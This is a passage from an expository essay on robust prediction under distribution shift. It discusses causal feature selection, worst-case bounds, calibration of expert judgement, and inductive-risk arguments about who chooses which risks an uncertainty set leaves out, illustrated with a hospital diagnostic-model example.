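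Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features qualified: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader "arguably causal" group, with 17 features in total, also included features such as obesity and exercise, which may affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model on each group and on all the features, choosing the settings that worked best in the training domains.

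In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models trained on only the causal features lost no less accuracy between domains, and in 7 tasks they lost significantly more. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all 5 tasks where the researchers could try it. Methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

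Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a mistake in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the broader group, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost nothing beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where removing the skill being tested, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy in the new domain.

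The strict causal groups were often tiny. The group for predicting death in hospital contained 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The study therefore shows how much information a strict selection discards, but gives less evidence about whether the remaining relations are stable. It also compares accuracy in particular new domains, whereas the theory's guarantee is of the best result under the worst possible intervention. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind.

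Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, using Nastl and Hardt's plots. In the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models, many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. Many of the other features had a stable relation to the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders.

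They also ran a simulation in which the effect of the non-causal features changes sign between training and testing, and the causal predictor performed better. This result mainly follows from how they designed the simulation. In their equation, the supposedly non-causal features help generate the outcome, so the example shows the value of leaving out unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

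Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. Frailty can be such a confounder if it affects both the outcome and recorded inputs such as weight. In their simulation, Y rises with X in every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Several methods designed for robustness made the same mistake as ordinary regression. Adding proxies for the confounder reduced the error, but Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of proxies can fully remove the ambiguity.

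Their evidence from real data is weaker. In eight benchmark datasets, they find changes in the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them, and treat this as a sign of hidden confounding. But separate changes in the inputs and in the outcome's mechanism would produce the same pattern. Some of the figures also look wrong. For hospital readmission, the paper gives the change in the relation as 2.03, but the measure it uses cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. The other three figures for that dataset imply a value of about 0.08.

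Their accuracy figures help to interpret Nastl and Hardt's result. For XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all the gain came from including features that experts consider plausible causes. For a neural network, adding the remaining features slightly reduced accuracy, from 73.8% to 73.3%.

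In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a modeller has partial causal knowledge and a few labelled cases from the new site. In their example, a skin-cancer model can use two causes and two symptoms. One symptom changes because skin tones differ between the populations, and nobody knows whether the other symptom changes too. That leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the uncertain symptom.

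For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a few labelled patients are enough to choose between the candidates if the candidates' errors at the new site differ enough. Doubling the number of patients halves the difference needed. If the difference is smaller than that, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge. Causal knowledge therefore helps most under large shifts, even if it is incomplete, because large shifts tend to produce large differences between the candidates. That fits the lung example, where the causal predictor does better only after a large change in the laboratory readings.

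The dispute matters for expert-defined sets because Nastl and Hardt's procedure resembles what a modeller would ask an expert to do. They carefully consulted the literature and listed the causes, yet many of the resulting relations still changed between domains. An expert may know that age affects an outcome without knowing whether the effect will be the same elsewhere.

### Which assumptions data can refute

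A missing arrow in a causal graph is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another. If age affects recovery only by influencing which drug a patient receives, then old and young patients on the same drug should recover equally often. The graph is wrong if they don't, which records from one hospital can show.

Passing such tests does not prove the graph right, because different graphs can imply the same independences. If age affects the choice of drug and the drug affects recovery, age and recovery are independent given the drug. They would also be independent given the drug if recovery affected the choice of drug and the drug affected age. Common sense rules out this second graph because recovery cannot change a patient's age, but it may not help when the variables are three laboratory measurements. Algorithms that infer graphs from data often find very little. In Nastl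 and Hardt's study, PC, a standard algorithm, identified direct causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks.

Records from several sites allow a more direct test of stability. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* describes how to combine the records of two sites, label each record with its origin, and test whether a variable still depends on the label once its direct causes are known. For the hospitals, the test compares the error among old patients, which is 0.30 at one and 0.40 at the other. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require about 350 old patients with verified diagnoses at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

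Passing the test shows only that the mechanism was similar at the sites compared. If half the old patients were frail at each of two earlier hospitals, the test would find no difference between them, but the bound would still fail at the third.

| Assumption | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Two recorded variables have no direct link | Records from one site, if the missing arrow implies an independence |
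| The model has the right form, such as a straight line | Errors on held-out records from one site |
| The error within each age group is the same across existing sites | Verified outcomes from more than one site |
| No unrecorded trait affects the error | Nothing in one site's age and error records; a measurement of the trait, or a change in error at another site |
| The error within each age group will be the same at the next site | Verified outcomes from the next site |

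When an assumption cannot be tested with data, a sensitivity analysis can show how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the second hospital would reject the model if its error exceeded 0.25. The modeller can vary the assumed share of frail patients among the old, without knowing the true share, to find where the error passes that limit.

| Frail share of old patients | Error among old patients | Total error with 45% old | Total error with 60% old |
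|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 62.5% | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.235 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

At the edge of the age-only set, where 60% of patients are old, the decision changes once more than 62.5% of the old patients are frail. A geriatrician might well consider such a hospital ordinary. The same calculation works for any other hidden trait, because the decision depends on whether the error among old patients could exceed 0.35. However, someone still has to judge whether an error that high is plausible.

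### Allowing for more than one causal model

Two papers from 2025 build this kind of doubt into the bound. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* takes the worst case over possible shifts and over every version of its linear model that fits the training data. Suppose the training sites never differed in a certain laboratory value, so its true effect could be anything from −C to C. If the value then shifts by d and the model gives it a weight of b, the shift can add as much as d²(C + |b|)² to the squared error. This term shrinks as b approaches zero. For large shifts, the best model gives the value no weight, but for small ones it gives it some, because the value still improves predictions for ordinary patients.

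The researchers tested this approach on gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 problems, they predicted the activity of one gene from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on untouched cells plus cells in which one of the three predictors had been switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off as in training, earlier robust methods did best. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off increased, the new method outperformed them by a growing margin.

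The approach requires the user to supply C, the limit on how large the unknown effects can be. It would also miss the frailty problem, because its model allows hidden confounders but assumes that their distribution is the same in training and deployment.

*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* replaces a single causal model with a range of them. Each variable is an intercept plus a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and the user sets limits on the intercepts, the weights and the noise. An optimiser then finds the combination under which a treatment policy performs worst. In the paper's example, a hospital analyst knows that a certain type of cholesterol causes heart attacks and strokes, but not how strongly. She can compare policies under the most harmful effect in a plausible range. If the range for a weight includes zero, the set also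 covers the possibility that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

In the paper's experiments, this gave more accurate evaluations than divergence balls, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely. It can also cover a change in frailty, because the outcome's own equation can be one of those that vary. But the limits have to be wide enough. The researchers set them by fitting the equations to different parts of the data, such as different cities, and taking the lowest and highest values. If the error among old patients ranged from 0.25 to 0.35 across earlier hospitals, limits set this way would still exclude 0.40. The researchers say their strongest assumption is that the direct causes of each uncertain variable are known. They consider this reasonable in fields with many trials, such as medicine.

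### Reading a robust bound

Singh and colleagues' warning about over-reliance applies especially to a worst-case error estimate like 0.22. Calling it a worst case makes it sound more trustworthy than the ordinary error estimate of 0.16, but it depends on everything the ordinary estimate does, plus a claim about other hospitals. An administrator who sees only the number cannot tell whether it allows for frailer patients.

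It helps to restate the bound as conditions at the new site. The hospital's bound means the error will be at most 0.22 if no more than 60% of patients are old and the model misdiagnoses no more than 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones. A clerk can check the share of old patients. Nobody can check the error rates until the hospital has verified diagnoses of its own, but its doctors can say whether their old patients are frailer, come from different clinics or have more illnesses at once.

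The administrator should also ask how many records the 30% comes from. If it came from 9 errors among 30 old patients, the true rate at the first hospital could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 50%. The bound could then be wrong even if the second hospital's patients were exactly like the first's. If the rate comes from thousands of patients, sampling error is a minor concern, and the administrator should focus on why the rate would be the same at the second hospital. A good answer would include the likely unrecorded causes of error, such as frailty, and how much each would have to differ before the hospital should reject the model. It is not enough to reply that age was the only variable expected to change.

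## How well experts foresee change

A clinician might predict that only the patients' ages will change, and that at most 60% of patients will be old. She is naming a variable that will change, limiting how much it will change, and ruling out changes in everything else. Each of these judgments requires a different kind of knowledge, and mistakes in them have different consequences.

If the expert names a variable that turns out not to change, the bound still holds but is weaker than necessary. Her limit of 60% excludes older populations, and by naming only age she also excludes frailer patients, different referrals and different scanners. If any of these occurs, the deployment distribution lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies.

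Ruling out changes is hard because so many are possible. Suppose a change in any of 20 factors other than age could raise the model's error, and each factor has a 2% chance of changing at the next hospital. If the factors change independently, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Research on structured expert judgement has mainly tested whether experts can put limits on an unknown number. The clinician does something similar when she says 60%, but less similar when she dismisses everything except age.

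### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed the most thoroughly tested method, now known as the classical model, in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe it in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the study's target questions and a set of seed questions. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. She believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between the 5th and the 95th.

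For the hospital, the target might be the share of old patients at the second hospital, and the seeds might be the same share at ten other hospitals that have not yet published their figures. Seed questions should come from the expert's own field. Colson and Cooke warn against asking, for example, what the population of Venice is, because experts answer such questions no better than other people do, and their answers do not predict how well they do in their field.

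If an expert's percentiles are right, about one true value in ten should fall outside her ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that if such an expert answered ten questions, three or more true values would fall outside her ranges by chance with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002.

The full accuracy score also takes account of the medians. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, the analysts compute

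2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds this number. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score that rewards narrow ones. This score compares the expert's distribution with a uniform distribution over a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers. It equals Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to interval i and rᵢ is the share of the background range that the interval covers.

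Suppose the background range for the share of old patients is 10% to 70%. Clinician A answers 25%, 40% and 55%, and clinician B answers 36%, 40% and 44%. Their information scores on that question are 0.37 and 1.50. If these are also their averages over ten seed questions, the scores might look like this.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0, 2, 4, 4 |
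| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| Information | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Combined score (the product) | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

The accuracy score mostly determines an expert's weight because it varies far more than the information score. Colson and Cooke report that information scores usually differ between the experts in a study by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The model also gives zero weight to experts below an accuracy cut-off, which is set to produce the best combined result, so clinician B might have no influence.

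Clinician B thought there was a 5% chance that the share of old patients would exceed her upper limit, but it exceeded it at four of the ten hospitals. Age-only uncertainty sets built from her limits would have left out all four.

The score is a rough measure with only ten questions. If two true values had fallen below an expert's ranges, two above, and six inside them, split evenly around the median, the full formula would give 0.10, while simply counting misses would give 0.01. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five accuracy measures on 6,864 expert estimates and found that they behave differently. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) introduces a version of the score that does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

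### How many experts are well calibrated

Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects such as volcanoes, infections and air traffic control. Only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the collection to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts scored above the threshold, nearly the same proportion.

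A low score can mean that an expert's ranges are too narrow or that her medians are consistently too high or too low. Ranges that are too wide lower the score much less. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of her medians, still scores 0.55. With ten questions, an expert can score below about 0.001 only if some true values fall outside her ranges. The many scores below 0.0001 therefore suggest that overconfidence is common and often severe.

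Experts in the same field can differ greatly in accuracy. In one of the studies, nine specialists estimated how much damage invasive species carried by ships had done to the North American Great Lakes. The seed questions were about figures for fishing, wildlife watching and water use that government agencies had not yet released. The specialists' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million.

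A hospital cannot identify good forecasters by their seniority. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance on questions with known answers.

About 80% of the 33 studies had at least one expert above the threshold, and about two-thirds had at least two. So a hospital that consults several clinicians and tests them has a fair chance of finding one who is well calibrated. If it consults only one, the chance that the clinician is well calibrated is about one in four.

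### Weighted panels and equal panels

The classical model combines the experts' distributions into a weighted average. In the Great Lakes study, only two of the nine specialists received any weight. Their weighted average had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally. The medians were similar, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider under equal weighting.

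That comparison favours the weighted panel because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. In cross-validation, which is fairer, the analysts set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions, test both panels on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that the weighted panel had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 2 in 10 million.

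The weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower. Their accuracy score on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so pooling many overconfident people with equal weight produced roughly calibrated ranges. The experts' individual ranges are often too narrow, but they lie in different places, and the pooled range covers most of them.

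This matters when the modeller turns the panel's answer into an uncertainty set, because a set that is too narrow can give a false bound. The combined score rewards narrowness as well as accuracy, so a better score doesn't show that a weighted panel makes the safer set. An equal panel may be the better default for a robust bound, although the difference between 0.43 and 0.54 comes from very small test sets and may not be meaningful.

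The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. In 13 of the 33 earlier studies, the usual version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert.

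Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are mostly noise, as critics have suggested, since anyone can be tired or get an unlucky set of questions. In each of 49 studies, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the noise explanation may hold in about a fifth of the studies.

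The shuffling test shows that some people are consistently better at answering seed questions, but not that they are better at the target questions, which usually have no known answers. Colson and Cooke say that researchers later observed the targets in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote all three of these evaluations, although he has made the data public.

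### Reducing overconfidence

Some protocols try to improve the experts' answers before anyone scores them. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, read everyone else's, and revise their own over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately before and after discussing their differences. Discussion can bring up a change that only one expert has thought of, such as the new clinic's referrals, but Colson and Cooke note that such methods can fail to overcome bad group dynamics. They also report that remote panels for the World Health Organization did worse than the panels in their collection, most of which met in person, and suggest that the remote format may be the reason.

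The way an analyst combines experts' answers can also create overconfidence. Suppose one clinician expects 20% to 30% of patients to be old and another expects 50% to 60%. Averaging their limits gives 35% to 45%, a range neither believes. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities. In the 33 studies, panels that averaged the limits had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 cases, while the lowest score for any panel that averaged the distributions equally was 0.04. A modeller who builds an uncertainty set from several experts should therefore not average their limits.

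Asking for ranges also improves single-number estimates. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the weighted pool.

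### Experts in machine learning studies

None of the robust-learning experiments described so far scores a real expert's forecast of a shift.

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians what would have happened to a recorded patient under a different treatment. The answers can fill gaps in off-policy evaluation where doctors never tried the treatment that the new policy recommends.

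Adding the answers to the data as extra records would bias the result. Suppose half of all patients always recover and the other half never do, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The data contain one patient of each kind, and a clinician adds that the patient who recovered would also have done so under the other treatment. If this answer is added as a third record, two of the three records show recovery and the estimate rises to 0.67. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between what happened and what the clinician says would have happened, which keeps the mix of patients the same.

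They tested the method on toy problems and a healthcare-inspired simulator, where it beat standard estimators even when the annotations were biased, noisy or incomplete. The tests show how useful reasonably good annotations would be, but they don't measure the quality of clinicians' annotations. They also point out that the usual way of consulting experts, asking whether a policy's recommendations look reasonable, is hard to standardise and may suffer from confirmation bias.

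Nastl and Hardt's sorting of features comes closest to a direct test of causal judgement, and many of the supposed causes turned out to have unstable relations to the outcome. But they did not ask anyone to predict which relations would stay the same, the judgement the age-only set most depends on.

Cooke's method could test that prediction if the modeller asked for it as a number. He could ask clinicians to give a 90% range for the error among old patients at several hospitals that have measured it but not published it, rather than asking whether the error will change. A clinician who is sure that nothing will change would answer with something like 28% to 32%, and she would score poorly if the true values were often 40%.

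A modeller could put the same questions to a language model, which can supply percentiles and a list of possible changes at almost no cost. Even if the model is badly calibrated, a clinician may find a change on the list that she forgot. Using the model's answers to rule changes out is riskier and would need the same testing. The model's training text may contain the answers to any published seed question, so the seed questions would have to use figures released after its training, as the Great Lakes figures came out after the interviews. Asking one model 20 times is also not like asking 20 experts, because all the answers come from the same training.

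### What a correct belief is worth

Calibration scores measure how often experts are right, but not how much a correct judgement helps. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) measures that benefit for one kind of belief. A decision-maker has an uncertainty set of possible conditions and believes that even the best decision would not perform above some modest level. This belief rules out every condition in the set under which some decision would perform better than that level.

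Pessimism about the best result can improve a guarantee. Suppose a hospital has to order one of two drugs before an outbreak. Drug A cures everyone with strain 1 and nobody else, and drug B does the same for strain 2. Any mix of the strains is possible, so in the worst case either drug cures nobody.

Now suppose an experienced doctor says that no single drug will cure more than 60% of the patients. If she is right, each strain accounts for between 40% and 60% of cases, because otherwise one of the drugs would cure more than 60%. Either drug then cures at least 40%. If she could say that no drug will cure more than 50%, the mix would have to be even and the guarantee would rise to 50%. (This is a version of Sturt's own toy example, with drugs in place of abstract numbers.)

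Sturt defines the value of human expertise as the largest improvement in the guarantee that such a belief can bring. In the example it is 0.5, from 0 to 50%. He proves that, under certain conditions, it equals the minimax gap:

value = min over θ [ max over x f(x, θ) ] − max over x [ min over θ f(x, θ) ]

Here x is the decision, θ is the unknown condition, and f is the result, where higher is better. In the first term, the decision-maker sees the condition before choosing. A hospital that knew the mix of strains could always cure at least half its patients. In the second term, the hospital must choose without knowing the mix and may cure nobody. If seeing the condition first would not improve the worst case, the belief cannot improve the guarantee either.

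The two assumptions are that the average of any two possible conditions is also possible, and that f is convex in θ, so a decision does no better under the average than it does on average under the two. Together they ensure that some decision guarantees η, the first term in the formula, under the strictest belief that the set allows, which is that the best decision achieves only η. If no single decision achieved η under all the conditions that remain, averaging a few of those conditions would give another possible condition under which every decision falls short of η. That is impossible, because η is already the lowest that the best decision can achieve.

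The result would no longer apply if only one strain could circulate and nobody knew which. One of the drugs would always cure everybody, so the doctor's belief would contradict the set instead of narrowing it. The minimax gap would be 1, but the value of her expertise would be 0.

### When the belief is wrong

Sturt's main example is a shop whose best past selection of products earned $21 per customer. The parent company is considering a new selection. The sales data are compatible with many patterns of demand, and under some of them the new selection would earn only $20.50. But the shop's manager knows the customers, so the company believes her selection was close to the best possible.

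Sturt plots the new selection's guaranteed revenue against every possible answer to the question of how far, so the company does not have to give an exact one. The company can see from the plot what it gains if the belief is right and what it risks if it is wrong.

| Most that the best possible selection could earn | Guaranteed revenue of the new selection | Change from $21 |
|---|---|---|
| $23.88 | $23.88 | +13.7% |
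| $30.00 | $22.10 | +5.2% |
| $33.78 | $21.00 | 0% |
| $40.00 (no belief needed) | $20.50 | −2.4% |

The change guarantees the company a gain of 5.2% if the $30 figure is right, with a possible loss of 2.4% if it is wrong. Judged by these two worst cases, the change is worth making if the figure has more than a 31% chance of being right. A belief can therefore be useful even if its holder is badly calibrated, as long as a mistake causes only a small loss.

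The limit on the loss holds only if the original set contains the true pattern of demand. The belief is about how good the best result could be, not which variables will shift. Sturt's examples are numerical, and he did not test whether real managers or dispatchers hold correct beliefs.

His way of presenting the result would still work for the clinician who says that only ages will change. The age-only bound of 0.22 depends on her being right, while the joint bound of 0.32 holds whichever variables change, as long as the shift stays within the cap of 2. ROPE reports only the bound that depends on the expert. Reporting both would show the administrator how much the bound depends on the clinician's judgement.

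If the second hospital can tolerate an error of 0.35, it can adopt the model whether or not she is right. If it can tolerate only 0.25, the decision depends on her claim that only age will change. A good score on seed questions about patients' ages would be little evidence for that claim, because those questions test only her limit on the share of old patients.

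## Who should decide which risks are left out

If a clinician says that only the patients' ages will change, the uncertainty set leaves out frailer patients, who will be misdiagnosed more often if they do arrive. How likely they are to arrive is a question of fact. Whether that chance is small enough to ignore also depends on how bad it would be to ignore it and be wrong, and clinical training gives no special authority on that.

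Suppose the second hospital knows that 45% of its patients are old. Its doctors now misdiagnose 21% of patients in every age group, so it will adopt the model only if the bound is below 0.21. The number of misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients depends on whether the old patients are frailer than those at the first hospital.

| | Old patients no frailer | Old patients frailer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the model | 190 | 235 |
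| Keep present practice | 210 | 210 |

The hospital adopts the model if the set leaves out frailty, which gives a bound of 0.19, but not if the set includes it, which raises the bound to 0.235. Adopting the model prevents 20 misdiagnoses if patients are not frailer and adds 25 if they are. If every misdiagnosis counts the same, adoption is better on average as long as the chance of frailer patients is below 20/45, or 44%. If the hospital thinks that causing a misdiagnosis is four times as bad as failing to prevent one, the limit falls to 20/120, or 17%. A clinician who puts the chance at 30% has fully answered the factual question, but the hospital can't tell whether frailty belongs in the set until it decides how to weigh the two harms.

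### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this risk makes ethical judgments part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be will "depend on how serious a mistake would be". We need more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

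"Only the ages will change" is a hypothesis of this kind. A clinician who accepts it has in effect chosen a limit like the 44% or the 17%, perhaps without noticing.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to choices scientists make before reaching a conclusion. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. The researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, classify ambiguous tissue samples and pick a model of how risk varies with dose. Some toxicologists assumed a threshold below which dioxin does no harm, and others assumed that the risk falls steadily towards zero as the dose falls. The studies could not settle the matter, because 50 rats at each dose are too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment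 as those that did not.

A modeller makes similar choices when he tests whether error rates differ between hospitals. With 100 elderly patients at each of two hospitals, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a rise in error from 0.30 to 0.40 about two times in three. A test at the 20% level would miss it about four times in ten, but would also report a difference in one of every five comparisons between hospitals with the same error rate. Misses harm frail patients and false alarms harm patients whom the model would have helped, so the modeller is choosing between these groups even if he uses 5% out of habit.

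In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have foreseeable consequences. She does not think that values may count as evidence themselves. For example, wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

### Reporting probabilities and hedging

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might justify giving it to a pet monkey but not to a child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both the vet and the doctor. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use.

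One hospital may use a diagnostic model to suggest an extra blood test, and another may use the same model to decide who goes to surgery. A single uncertainty set will be too wide for the first use or too narrow for the second.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, which is also a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. In practice, the objection matters most when the probability is close to a hospital's limit. A hospital with a limit of 17% would reverse its decision if the reported figure were 20% instead of 15%, while one with a limit of 44% would decide the same way at 30% and 35%.

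Douglas's more practical objection to Jeffrey is that scientists' choices about samples and significance levels have already shaped a probability by the time it reaches the public, and decision-makers never see those choices.

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz gave a broader version of Jeffrey's reply, arguing that scientists can hedge a claim, for example by giving a range or stating its assumptions, until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A robust bound is already hedged in this way. Apart from sampling error, "If at most 60% of patients are old and the error within each age group stays the same, the total error is at most 0.22" is true whether or not frailer patients arrive. Critics object that a claim hedged this heavily may be too weak to guide anyone, and that someone must still decide which doubts are reasonable. To act on the bound, a hospital has to judge whether its assumptions are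 safe to rely on, and the modeller has already chosen which assumptions to offer.

Philosophers of science have since moved towards Rudner's view. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift towards giving outside values more influence in every phase of research.

### Nested sets

An expert could act on both replies by supplying several nested sets and estimating, for each, the chance that the next hospital lies outside it. A body that answers for the result, such as a hospital board, would then choose among them. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) makes a similar proposal for scientific advice in general. Experts would develop several policy packages for different social goals without committing to any of them. ROPE would fit this arrangement well because Singh and colleagues leave the size of the shift as a setting, so an evaluator can run the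 method at several sizes.

For the hospital, the clinician's answer might look like this. Every set assumes that the error among young patients stays at 0.10.

| Set | Largest share of old patients | Highest error among them | Chance that the next hospital lies outside | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 45% | 0.30 | 50% | 0.19 |
| Plausible | 60% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.22 |
| Unlikely | 60% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.28 |
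| Barely possible | 75% | 0.50 | 1% | 0.40 |

A hospital that now misdiagnoses 30% of its patients can adopt the model with only a 10% chance of losing the guarantee, but one that misdiagnoses 21% would have to accept a 50% chance. The clinician doesn't need to know either hospital's current error rate or how it weighs different mistakes.

This means the clinician no longer chooses the cut-off, but she still makes some of the value judgement when she chooses how the nested sets widen. Between the first set and the second, she allowed a larger share of old patients and left their error at 0.30. She could instead have kept the share at 45% and allowed frailer patients, which gives a bound of 0.235. If a board stops at the second set, whom it protects depends on whether she first widened the range for the share of old patients or for their frailty.

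Ranking the sets by probability does not solve this, because many sets can have the same probability. Suppose the next hospital has an 80% chance of being like the "likely" case, a 10% chance of having 60% old patients, and a 10% chance of having frailer old patients, for whom the model's error is 0.40. The board asks for a set that covers 90% of the probability. Leaving out the older population gives a bound of 0.235, and leaving out the frailer one gives 0.22. Choosing the set with the lower bound is not neutral, because it excludes the frailer patients on the grounds that the model does worst on them.

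Choosing a label also takes judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion partly by looking at the form in which advisers must communicate their results. If "barely possible" means a chance below 5%, a clinician who thinks the chance is between 2% and 8% has to decide whether the label applies, and will probably ask which mistake would be worse.

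Nesting is still an improvement on a single set. *Inductive risk* states the ideal of value-free science as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible", and by that standard even a partial separation has some value. The board can improve the nesting further by asking the clinician to describe in words who is outside each set, and by asking a second clinician to draw her own nesting. If the clinicians disagree about whom to leave out first, the board knows it has a choice to make.

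### What maxmin expected utility leaves open

A board might hope that decision theory would choose the set for it. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule a foundation in people's preferences, in a theory called maxmin expected utility. It covers a person who chooses the action a that maximises

minimum over Q in C of E_Q[ u(a) ]

where C is a set of probability distributions and u measures how good the result is. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she followed this rule for some set C. The most distinctive condition is that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions, someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. If she tosses a coin to pick the colour, she has an even chance of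 winning whatever the urn contains, and she may well prefer that.

The theory infers the set C from a person's choices, so it doesn't establish which set she should use. Two administrators with the same records can satisfy all the theory's conditions and still have different sets. A large set may mean that an administrator knows little about the next hospital, or just that she is cautious. The theorem supports taking the worst case over a set, but it doesn't show that frailty belongs in that set.

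Jeffrey noticed a similar gap in the older minimax rule, which minimises the greatest risk. The worst case depends on what each experimenter values, so two experimenters with the same evidence can guard against different states of the world. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

### Who gains from a small or a large set

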